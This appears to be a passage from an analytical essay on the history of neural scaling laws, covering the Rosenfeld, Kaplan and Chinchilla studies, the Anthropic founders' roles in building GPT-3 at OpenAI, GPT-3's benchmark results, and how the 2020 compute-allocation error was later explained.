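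So at least one investor knew of the power laws about two years before the OpenAI paper. This doesn't show that he or anyone else paid for a larger model because of them.

### One equation for model and data

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came closest to the January 2020 paper. They worked at MIT, Harvard, York University, Tel Aviv University and a start-up called Neural Magic. The core of their equation is:

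error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

Here n is the amount of training data and m is the number of parameters. The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a model, and c is the error that remains at any scale. A further adjustment covers very small models that do little better than guessing.

They tested the equation on six image datasets and three text datasets. For text, they repeatedly halved the data, down to 1/32 of the original, and repeatedly divided the model's parameters by four, down to 1/4,096. Then they fitted the equation to only the small cases and used it to predict the larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, they fitted it to models up to 1/16 of full size trained on up to 1/8 of the data, and the predictions for everything larger had a mean error of 4.5%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of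 about 100 million words from Wikipedia, the mean error was 0.5%.

They even had a formula for spending compute. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so they asked which combination reaches a given error with the smallest product. With a set to 1, calculus gives:

α / n^α = β × b / m^β

When a laboratory divides its compute optimally between data and parameters, 1% more data lowers the error by the same amount as 1% more parameters. If one helped more, the laboratory could lower the error further by shifting compute toward it. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived this in the closing discussion of their paper but did not test it with training runs.

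Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the similarity to their own equation for size and data, and said they had finished their work before one version of the other team's results appeared. Two groups had arrived at much the same idea within months of each other, one of them without OpenAI's money or staff. This is good evidence for the founders' reply about the science, but weaker evidence about spending. The largest text model in the Rosenfeld study had 41 million parameters, and few executives would approve a project costing millions of dollars by extrapolating from a model that small.

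### The graph of rising compute

The tenfold yearly growth in compute that Anthropic cites matches the rate in *AI and Compute*, a post that Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI in May 2018. Hernandez later joined Anthropic.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the total arithmetic used to train each system, in petaflop/s-days. If a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by chip speed, training time and an assumed utilization rate. The chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, includes systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information for an estimate.

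OpenAI (2018) charted the compute used to train AI systems, starting with AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. Ganguli and colleagues recall that a graduate student trained AlexNet on two GPUs for a few thousand dollars. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the most compute. OpenAI found that compute rose more than 300,000-fold over the period, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law (the long-running trend for computer chips), it would have risen only sevenfold. The first version of OpenAI's post, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling, which would have produced a 12-fold rise.

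The chart has only fifteen systems, chosen partly because they used so much compute, so it tracks the most extreme projects rather than typical laboratories. None of the fifteen is a large general language model like the GPT series. More importantly, the chart shows how much compute laboratories were using but not how much each additional unit improved the results, and many industries spend more every year without a predictable return.

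In their reply, the founders treat these two trends as one. Baidu's researchers and the Rosenfeld team had published evidence of predictable returns, while the best-known evidence of rising compute came from a chart by Amodei and Hernandez. Critics can fairly object that the founders shouldn't use their own publicity to show that everyone already knew. But other laboratories built most of the systems on the chart, and compute would have grown just as fast up to 2018 if nobody had plotted it.

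### What the 2020 paper added

Most parts of the January 2020 paper had some precedent. Kaplan and colleagues described the Baidu studies as perhaps the closest earlier work to theirs. They also pointed to a 2019 paper by Komatsuzaki, with parallels to their findings on dividing compute, and to Google's EfficientNet image models, whose accuracy seemed to follow an approximate power law in model size. The Rosenfeld study had already left word embeddings out of the parameter count, as they did.

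The scale of the experiments was new, at least for text:

| Study | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Largest text collection | What the fitted laws cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | 95,000 to 193 million (speech) | 40% of a billion-word dataset | Data, and the model size that suits it |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | About 5,000 to 41 million (text) | 100 million words | Data and model size together |
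| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 768 to 1.5 billion (text) | 16 billion words | Data, model size, training time and compute |

The OpenAI group's advance on data was mainly to use far more text. Its largest dataset was about 1,000 times the size of its smallest, a range not much wider than the factor of 400 in Baidu's experiments on words. Its models covered a much wider range of sizes than those in either earlier study.

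Kaplan and colleagues' biggest addition was the compute law. They measured how a language model's loss falls as compute grows over eight orders of magnitude, using the same unit, petaflop/s-days, that Amodei and Hernandez had used in 2018. Hestness and colleagues had suggested projecting compute from their curves, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had written down a formula for using it efficiently, but neither team had made this measurement. A laboratory buys compute directly and knows its price, so a law for compute is easier to turn into a budget than a law for words or parameters.

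"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also measured the best way to divide compute between model size and training data, for which Rosenfeld and colleagues had only derived a formula. The resulting rule later needed correcting, but in 2020 a laboratory could use it to decide how large a model to train and on how much data.

The OpenAI group's use of transformers was only partly new, since Rosenfeld and colleagues had included one, a 41-million-parameter Transformer-XL. The OpenAI group showed that the regularity continued in transformers up to 1.5 billion parameters. Companies could train this kind of network on thousands of chips at once.

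### Who believed it?

By 2020, specialists had not settled how deep learning improves with scale. Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had yet to conclude that power laws hold across most of deep learning. They were puzzled that Sun and colleagues had reported that same year that image recognition improves with the logarithm of the amount of data, rather than following a power law. Rosenfeld and colleagues still described using small models to design large ones as trial and error.

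The published doubts from 2018 to 2020 were mostly about cost. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) responded to the OpenAI chart by arguing that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* projected training times of decades to centuries. In July 2020, two months after OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* forecast that the compute needed for further progress would "rapidly become technically and economically prohibitive" and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods.

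These writers doubted that anyone could keep paying for more compute, but none denied that it had produced better systems. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* calls it central to the improvement. This supports the founders' view that the trend was visible, but it weakens the further argument that somebody else was bound to follow it, because informed observers expected the spending to reach a limit.

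They were researchers, though, so their forecasts are only indirect evidence of what executives and investors thought, and there is little direct evidence. Hao's story about Bill Gates suggests that a working demonstration could persuade a sceptic at Microsoft in 2019, before the equations were public. Hestness and colleagues cite a paper by Google researchers who wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words by combining many smaller networks. The paper doesn't show that Google had approved a budget for this, but it makes it harder to argue that only OpenAI was thinking on this scale.

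Baidu is the best test of whether knowing the power laws was enough to make a company build a very large model, because its own researchers had published them. It had the results from 2017, more than two years before GPT-3, but Ganguli and colleagues list its Ernie 3.0 Titan among the models of similar scale that companies announced only after GPT-3. The delay doesn't prove that Baidu's management doubted the power laws, because its researchers had also warned that training such large models would take decades on existing machines, and a manager who believed both findings had good reason to wait.

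## What did the founders do in the making of GPT-3?

Dario Amodei proposed building GPT-3 at its full scale and then led the research. Brown and Mann did much of the engineering, while Kaplan and McCandlish used their equations to help decide how large the model should be and how much text to train it on. But Alec Radford had developed the first GPT, and Ilya Sutskever had argued early for scaling up models of this kind. Of the 31 people credited on the GPT-3 paper, 25 did not found Anthropic. Amodei has said that he did not have the authority to decide how OpenAI released and deployed its models.

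### From GPT-2 to ten thousand chips

In Hao's history, the project grew out of two lines of work at OpenAI. Radford's first GPT had done well enough for the company to give him more computing power. Amodei was overseeing research on training AI systems from human preferences, and one of his teams had used the method to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. He wanted to repeat the experiment with a system that could hold a conversation about values, but the first GPT was too limited for that. So he and Radford worked together. Radford collected a larger and more varied body of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

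Many people at OpenAI had doubted that language alone would lead very far. They reconsidered after GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word but could do other language tasks passably. Meanwhile, the robotics team was making slow and expensive progress with a mechanical hand. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, though probably not enough on their own.

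OpenAI had already enlarged GPT-2 somewhat for the demonstration to Gates in April 2019, but Amodei wanted a much larger increase. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand V100s, Nvidia's best chips for training at the time, and he proposed using all of them at once to train a single model. Some researchers wanted to grow the model gradually because they thought this was more scientific and predictable. Three of OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei for different reasons. Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Soon afterwards Amodei became vice president of research.

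The number of chips mattered because it affected how long training would take. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. If each V100 ran at 30 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of its rated peak, training would have taken roughly 12 days on ten thousand chips, four months on a thousand, and most of a decade on a few dozen.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* supports the outline of Hao's story. Its contribution statement credits Amodei with having "designed and led the research", and the team trained its models on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. But they used only part of that cluster, so OpenAI may never have run all ten thousand chips at once, which is what Amodei had wanted. It is also unclear how much the scaling laws helped him win the argument. The equations were a good answer to colleagues who wanted predictability, but the founders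 were still working them out when he made the proposal in 2019.

Brockman supported the plan but apparently didn't get a place on the project. According to a Wall Street Journal feature that To Vima republished, he had known the Amodeis before they joined OpenAI and had tried to recruit Dario for its founding team. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* cites the newspaper's report that Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the language models. Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays* adds that Daniela Amodei, who was co-leading the work, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join, and that Altman sided with the Amodeis.

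These accounts all come from one newspaper's reporting, so they don't corroborate one another. The GPT-3 paper is at least consistent with them on Brockman. The team thanked him for helping to run evaluations but did not list him as an author. Daniela Amodei is not in the author list or the acknowledgements. If she did co-lead the project, her role was probably managerial.

### Who did what

Six of the eight people on the longer list of Anthropic's founders signed the paper. The two missing are Daniela Amodei and Olah. The contribution statement divides the work roughly as follows:

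| Work | Future Anthropic founders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Design and leadership of the research | Dario Amodei | |
| Models and training software | Brown, Mann, Amodei | Prafulla Dhariwal, Nick Ryder, Daniel Ziegler, Jeffrey Wu |
| Training experiments | Brown, Amodei, Mann | Ryder |
| Collecting and filtering text | Mann | Radford |
| Forecasting the gains from scale | Kaplan, McCandlish | |
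| Making the chips run efficiently | | Scott Gray, Benjamin Chess, Christopher Berner and four others |
| Software for testing the models | Mann, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown | Melanie Subbiah, Tom Henighan, Girish Sastry |
| Ethics, bias and misuse | Clark | Sandhini Agarwal, Amanda Askell, Ariel Herbert-Voss and others |

Some of the people in the last column, including Henighan and Askell, later worked at Anthropic but were not founders, while Radford and Sutskever never worked there. Radford had been the first to show that language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. He also advised on language processing and suggested tests. Sutskever was an "early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models" and advised five of the engineers and researchers, including Radford.

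The founders also built on other people's engineering. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a V100 chip had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to split every layer across several chips and put different layers on different sets of chips. Rewon Child and Mark Chen had developed an early version of this method, and Dhariwal had written an early version of the code and found ways to save memory.

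People outside the founders' circle were also interested in scale. The GPT-3 paper's acknowledgements thank David Luan for initial support in scaling up the project, and Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano for early discussions of how language models scale. The critics have good grounds for putting Dario Amodei at the centre of the story, but he needed most of the company to carry out his plan. In a 2020 talk (transcript hosted by CEO Interviews), Brown called GPT-3 a huge undertaking that involved almost all of the OpenAI team.

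### How the scaling laws entered the design

According to the GPT-3 paper's contribution statement, Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and applied the scaling laws to decisions about the model and its data. This fits Anthropic's less specific statement that its founders' results "in part" justified the effort.

The scaling-law analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had its clearest effect on the balance between model size and training text. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from 2019, had 355 million parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. One of the smaller models in the GPT-3 series had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Each took about 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, but OpenAI used a much larger model and less text, citing that analysis as the reason.

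The 2020 study had also found that, within a certain range, a network's shape hardly affects its loss. The team could therefore choose GPT-3's proportions to spread the work evenly over the chips, without searching for the shape with the lowest loss. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and the study's formula, 12 × layers × width², gives 174 billion parameters.

Larger models can also make good use of larger batches. The team measured how much the suggested parameter changes varied from one sample of text to another and used the result to set the batch size. The smallest of the eight models processed half a million tokens per update, and GPT-3 processed 3.2 million. GPT-3 therefore needed about 94,000 updates to process 300 billion tokens, compared with 600,000 for the smallest model.

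GPT-3 still needed far more text than the 23 billion tokens in the scaling study. Most of the new material came from Common Crawl, which was large enough but full of poor writing. The team trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled its better collections, and used it with other filters to cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team then added books, Wikipedia and WebText2, for a total of about 500 billion tokens. Training drew more often on the sources the team considered better, so WebText2 made up about 4% of the collection but 22% of the text used in training.

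The scaling laws were only part of the argument for such a large model. GPT-2 could sometimes pick up a task from its prompt, but it did so poorly, answering only 4% of the questions correctly in one standard test. The GPT-3 team reasoned that this ability depends on storing many skills in the parameters, so it might improve with scale, as loss had. The 2020 equations couldn't predict whether it would, so the team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to find out.

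### GPT-3's budget in the 2020 equations

GPT-3's compute figure can be checked from its size and training data. At six operations per parameter per token, training 174.6 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model with 1.3 billion × C^0.73 parameters, where C is the minimum compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming training with small batches. A run at the practical batch size needs about twice that minimum, so for a budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, C is about 1,820 and the formula gives about 310 billion parameters. Using the full 3,640 as C would give about 520 billion.

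| | Parameters | Tokens the budget allows | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with C = 3,640 | 520 billion | 100 billion | 1.76 |
| Rule with C = 1,820 | 310 billion | 170 billion | 1.83 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | |

GPT-3's batches were well below the practical size, which the 2020 equations put at roughly 12 million tokens for a run this large, so the answer lies between the first two rows. Either way, under the rule, the model should have been about two to three times as large as GPT-3 and trained on roughly a third to a little over half as much text. The founders moved in the direction their formula advised, but not as far. They may have had practical reasons, since Kaplan and colleagues had observed that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the ideal.

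The measured loss is harder to compare because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives it only as a point on a chart. The point is close to the predicted curve, though the team adds that "a slight bending of the curve can perhaps be detected". The slope held up well, and it is a fairer test than the exact loss because the predicted values in the table apply to WebText2, while GPT-3 trained on a different mixture of data.

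The team did publish GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. Perplexity is, in effect, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. GPT-3 scored 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2, which is equivalent to a 16% fall in loss, from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word. GPT-3 used very roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, and the compute law predicts that such an increase would lower the loss on WebText2 by about 21%. The two percentages are reasonably close, given that the text was different and nobody had trained GPT-2 according to the rule.

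### What the extra scale bought

Fine-tuning a model for a particular task usually took thousands of examples and changed its parameters. In few-shot learning, the user instead puts a few examples in the prompt, without changing the parameters. For example, the prompt might list English words with their French translations, followed by a new word to translate. GPT-3's prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

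| Task | Best earlier result | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Questions in conversation about a text (CoQA) | 90.7 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 84.6 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| High-school reading exams (RACE) | 90.0 | 45.5 | 46.8 |

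The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for CoQA, where they measure overlap with the right answer. Most of the earlier systems had been trained specifically for the task they were tested on. GPT-3 beat the earlier systems on the first two tasks and fell far short on the last.

Other researchers had already used LAMBADA to argue against scaling. Accuracy had risen by only 1.5% between two recent models, although the second was about twice as large, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3's gain of 18 percentage points was strong evidence against that conclusion. Part of the gain came from the examples in the prompt, which showed the model that the answer had to be a single word. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so their benefit depended on model size.

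Arithmetic improved more abruptly. The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and got under 10% on everything harder. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. Under the parameter law, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 18%, but nobody could have predicted from that figure that the larger model would be able to add.

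The team also tested whether Americans could distinguish short news articles written by people from those written by a model, with about 80 participants for each model. Participants were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest model in the GPT-3 series, and 52% for GPT-3 itself, barely better than guessing.

Some tasks hardly benefited from scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and no model in the series could spell words backwards. The team had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. On the LAMBADA test, though, accuracy was 86.0% on the passages with no detected overlap, almost the same as on the whole set. Overall, across 42 tests, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples.

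### The paper, the product and the licence

OpenAI posted the paper in May 2020. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who saw the result as a vindication of scale, writes in *Scaling hypothesis* (2020) that the release had no blog post and drew "remarkably little interest from researchers". In June, the company opened an application programming interface, or API, that let outside developers send text to the model and get its continuation back. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that independent researchers told the New York Times they were surprised by how well GPT-3 could code, summarise and translate.

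The API was OpenAI's first commercial product. Selling access made sense for GPT-3, which was expensive to train but could generate 100 pages of text for a few cents' worth of electricity. In September 2020, Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, announced that it had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3. The licence let Microsoft build the model into its own products, while other customers continued to use the API.

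In Hao's account, Amodei initially wanted to hold the model back, but the API opened within weeks of the paper. Although he led the training, he told Big Technology that many of the important decisions "are not things that you control just by training the models". These included when to release a model, how to deploy it and how to present the company publicly. His group disagreed sharply with OpenAI's leadership about such decisions. Clark said the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views.

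These complaints are mostly about who made the decisions and whether the founders trusted them. They are weaker evidence that the founders thought GPT-3 too dangerous to sell. Clark led the paper's analysis of social harms. The team found that the groups it had monitored posed no immediate threat of misuse, though more reliable models could change that. Amodei praised the model to the New York Times for its "emergent quality". Fortune (2023) later reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model, which again suggests that the disagreement was over how to develop such systems rather than whether to develop them.

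OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020. It opened the post by celebrating the year's growth, and its first examples were GPT-3 and the API.

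## Were the 2020 laws right, and did their error matter?

Kaplan and colleagues were right that loss falls predictably with scale, but wrong about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. DeepMind showed in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat a model four times its size trained with about the same compute. Later researchers traced the 2020 error mostly to how the OpenAI group counted parameters and trained its smallest models. The error made GPT-3 and several later models larger and more expensive to run than necessary, but there is little evidence that it made anyone spend more on training.

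### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They looked for the compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, in three ways:

- Training curves: They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
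- Fixed budgets: They chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes. The smallest and largest models both did badly, so the losses formed a valley, and a fitted parabola gave its lowest point.
- One equation: They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. It has the same form as the core of the 2019 equation by Rosenfeld and colleagues, with E as the loss that remains at any scale.

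With compute fixed at C = 6ND, calculus gives a best model size that grows as C to the power β/(α + β).

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| DeepMind, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepMind, one equation | 0.46 | 0.54 |

If both exponents are 0.5, ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, the model would grow 5.4 times and the text only 1.9 times, and the gap widens with each further tenfold increase in compute. A trillion parameters is the best size at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days under the 2020 rule, but at about 1.5 million according to DeepMind's figures.

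The new split also largely removes the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own laws. If the amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, then under their data law loss can fall as compute to the power −0.048, almost the same as the −0.050 in their compute law.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates suggested that the best model for the same amount of computation would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

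| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 65.1 | 54.4 | |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. Chinchilla's MMLU score was already above the 63.4% that a group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach in June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks and four of the 57 MMLU subjects.

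The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different vocabulary and a different mixture of text. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare. But they also compared the model size the 2020 rule recommended for 10²¹ FLOP with the size their own rule recommended, and theirs did clearly better.

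### Why the two studies disagreed

The learning rate sets how much a training program changes the parameters at each update. It usually rises from near zero during a warm-up period and then declines. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for most runs, with 3,000 updates of warm-up and a decline to zero over the full 250,000. They found that the schedule hardly affected models trained to the end. But they also took losses from the middle of runs, when the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss, and that using the mid-run losses had helped produce the wrong split.

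Two papers tested that explanation in 2024, and neither supported it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied the main features of the 2020 method and then corrected them one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two text collections, the exponent for the best model size changed like this:

| Method | Exponent |
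|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model, with no decline at all | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because the 2020 group's raw measurements gave 0.88, which they then adjusted for batch size.

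A transformer's last layer turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this step out of their compute estimates. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

The warm-up distorted the results because it used 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Small models trained on small budgets used most of their text during the warm-up, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Because this estimate was too high at small budgets, the amount of text needed appeared to grow slowly with compute, and nearly all extra compute seemed best used on a larger model. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens added to the distortion by leaving small models with only a few hundred updates.

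Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, focused on the parameters that the 2020 group didn't count, mostly the embedding table. They approximated a model's total size as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the 2020 group's count, without embeddings. When N grows tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only about 3.5 times, from 5.7 million to 20 million. In models with billions of parameters, the embedding table is a small share of the total, so the two counts grow at nearly the same rate.

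They then used a refitted version of DeepMind's equation to simulate training curves for models in the size range of the 2020 study. When they left out embeddings, the curves gave an exponent of 0.78, although the equation implies 0.51. They also trained five very small models, which gave exponents of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them.

Pearce and Song call the way parameters were counted the primary cause of the gap. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, it explains a little over a third of the gap, still more than any other single correction. The two teams were partly explaining different numbers, since Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and Porian and colleagues the raw 0.88. Both teams trace the error to the small models, where the uncounted parameters and the long warm-up mattered most. Kaplan and colleagues got cleaner curves by leaving out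 embeddings, but this also biased their advice on compute budgets.

### An error in the correction

DeepMind's third estimate was faulty as well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the equation. For a model on Chinchilla's scale, the original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The original margin of error was also far too narrow. Justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

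The DeepMind team confirmed the cause. They had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it found the best values. The new fit is:

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter. Both are consistent with DeepMind's first two methods, so the correction strengthened the main result.

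Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, that the model sizes DeepMind had listed differed by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. They then deliberately altered the sizes. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding the same number to each made the ratio change as compute grew. Leaving out an embedding table has a similar effect to subtracting a constant, which helps explain why doing so skewed the 2020 results so much.

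### What the error cost

With 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore have paid for about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The table puts this beside GPT-3 and the two readings of the 2020 rule, with losses from the refitted equation:

| Use of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
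| 2020 rule, higher reading | 520 billion | 100 billion | 2.06 |
| 2020 rule, lower reading | 310 billion | 170 billion | 2.03 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 1.99 |

By this stage, even a 0.02 reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. According to the equation, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute. The same calculation gives about 50% for Gopher and 34% for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens.

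These estimates are rough because GPT-3's computing budget was about 100 times DeepMind's largest fixed budget, and its training text was different. Besiroglu and colleagues also excluded five runs that used very little text for the size of the model and did much worse than the equation predicts. Models trained on the least text for their size may therefore have wasted more computing power than the estimates suggest.

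GPT-3's extra parameters also wasted compute after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3 needed 3.4 times as much compute per token as a 51-billion-parameter model would have.

### Did the error feed the race?

OpenAI acknowledged that the 2020 analysis shaped GPT-3. For other laboratories, the evidence comes mostly from later researchers. Hoffmann and colleagues write that many developers trained on about 300 billion tokens "following Kaplan et al. (2020) and the training setup of GPT-3". Their account is close to first-hand for Gopher, because Jack Rae, Gopher's lead author, also worked on Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues say that the 2020 law influenced several models after GPT-3, including Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs. Pearce and Song blame it for the inefficient use of "vast amounts of compute", but they don't estimate how much.

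Developers seem to have followed the equation only loosely. The 2020 rule gives at least 440 billion parameters for Gopher's compute and at least 650 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG's. All five large models that DeepMind lists from the period, including these two and GPT-3, were smaller than the rule recommends for their compute. Four of the five were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, although their compute budgets differed by a factor of nearly three. This looks more like copying GPT-3's recipe than calculating a new split between parameters and data for each budget. If so, the error spread more through GPT-3's example than through the 2020 paper.

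Choosing the wrong split between model size and training data doesn't by itself raise the total bill, because the 2020 rule was about how to use a given amount of compute, not how much to buy. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers often know their budget in advance, from the number of chips they have and how long they can use them.

The error could still have encouraged spending indirectly, by making a larger budget look easier to use. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, much more than it needed under the 2020 rule. Under the 20-to-1 rule, it would have had to double its collection or train on the same text about twice.

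The 2020 compute law may also have overstated the gains from more compute, because it set no floor on the loss. It predicts that ten times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss by 11%. With the floor in the refitted equation, the cut is only about 3%. The two figures apply to different text, and GPT-3's measured loss stayed close to the 2020 line, so the true figure could lie between them. Anyone who relied on the 2020 forecast would have been too optimistic about the loss, though not necessarily about useful abilities.

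The error made the founders' advice less useful to rivals. A laboratory that knew in 2020 how to divide computing power better between model size and training data could have built a stronger model than GPT-3 for the same money. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed "the race to train larger and larger models" for models that performed worse than their compute allowed. So the mistake probably slowed progress per dollar until 2022, which counts slightly against the charge that the founders' work sped up the race. The founders didn't plan this, though, so they deserve no credit for it.

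### Where the laws stand now

The Chinchilla ratio has held up only for a narrow purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. The best ratio also seems to vary with the text. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek found it to be lower for higher-quality data.

Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. By the refitted equation, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter one could reach the same loss with about 2.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 1.8 trillion generated tokens. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*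 (2025) describes this as the second shift in practice, after the shift from larger models to more text.

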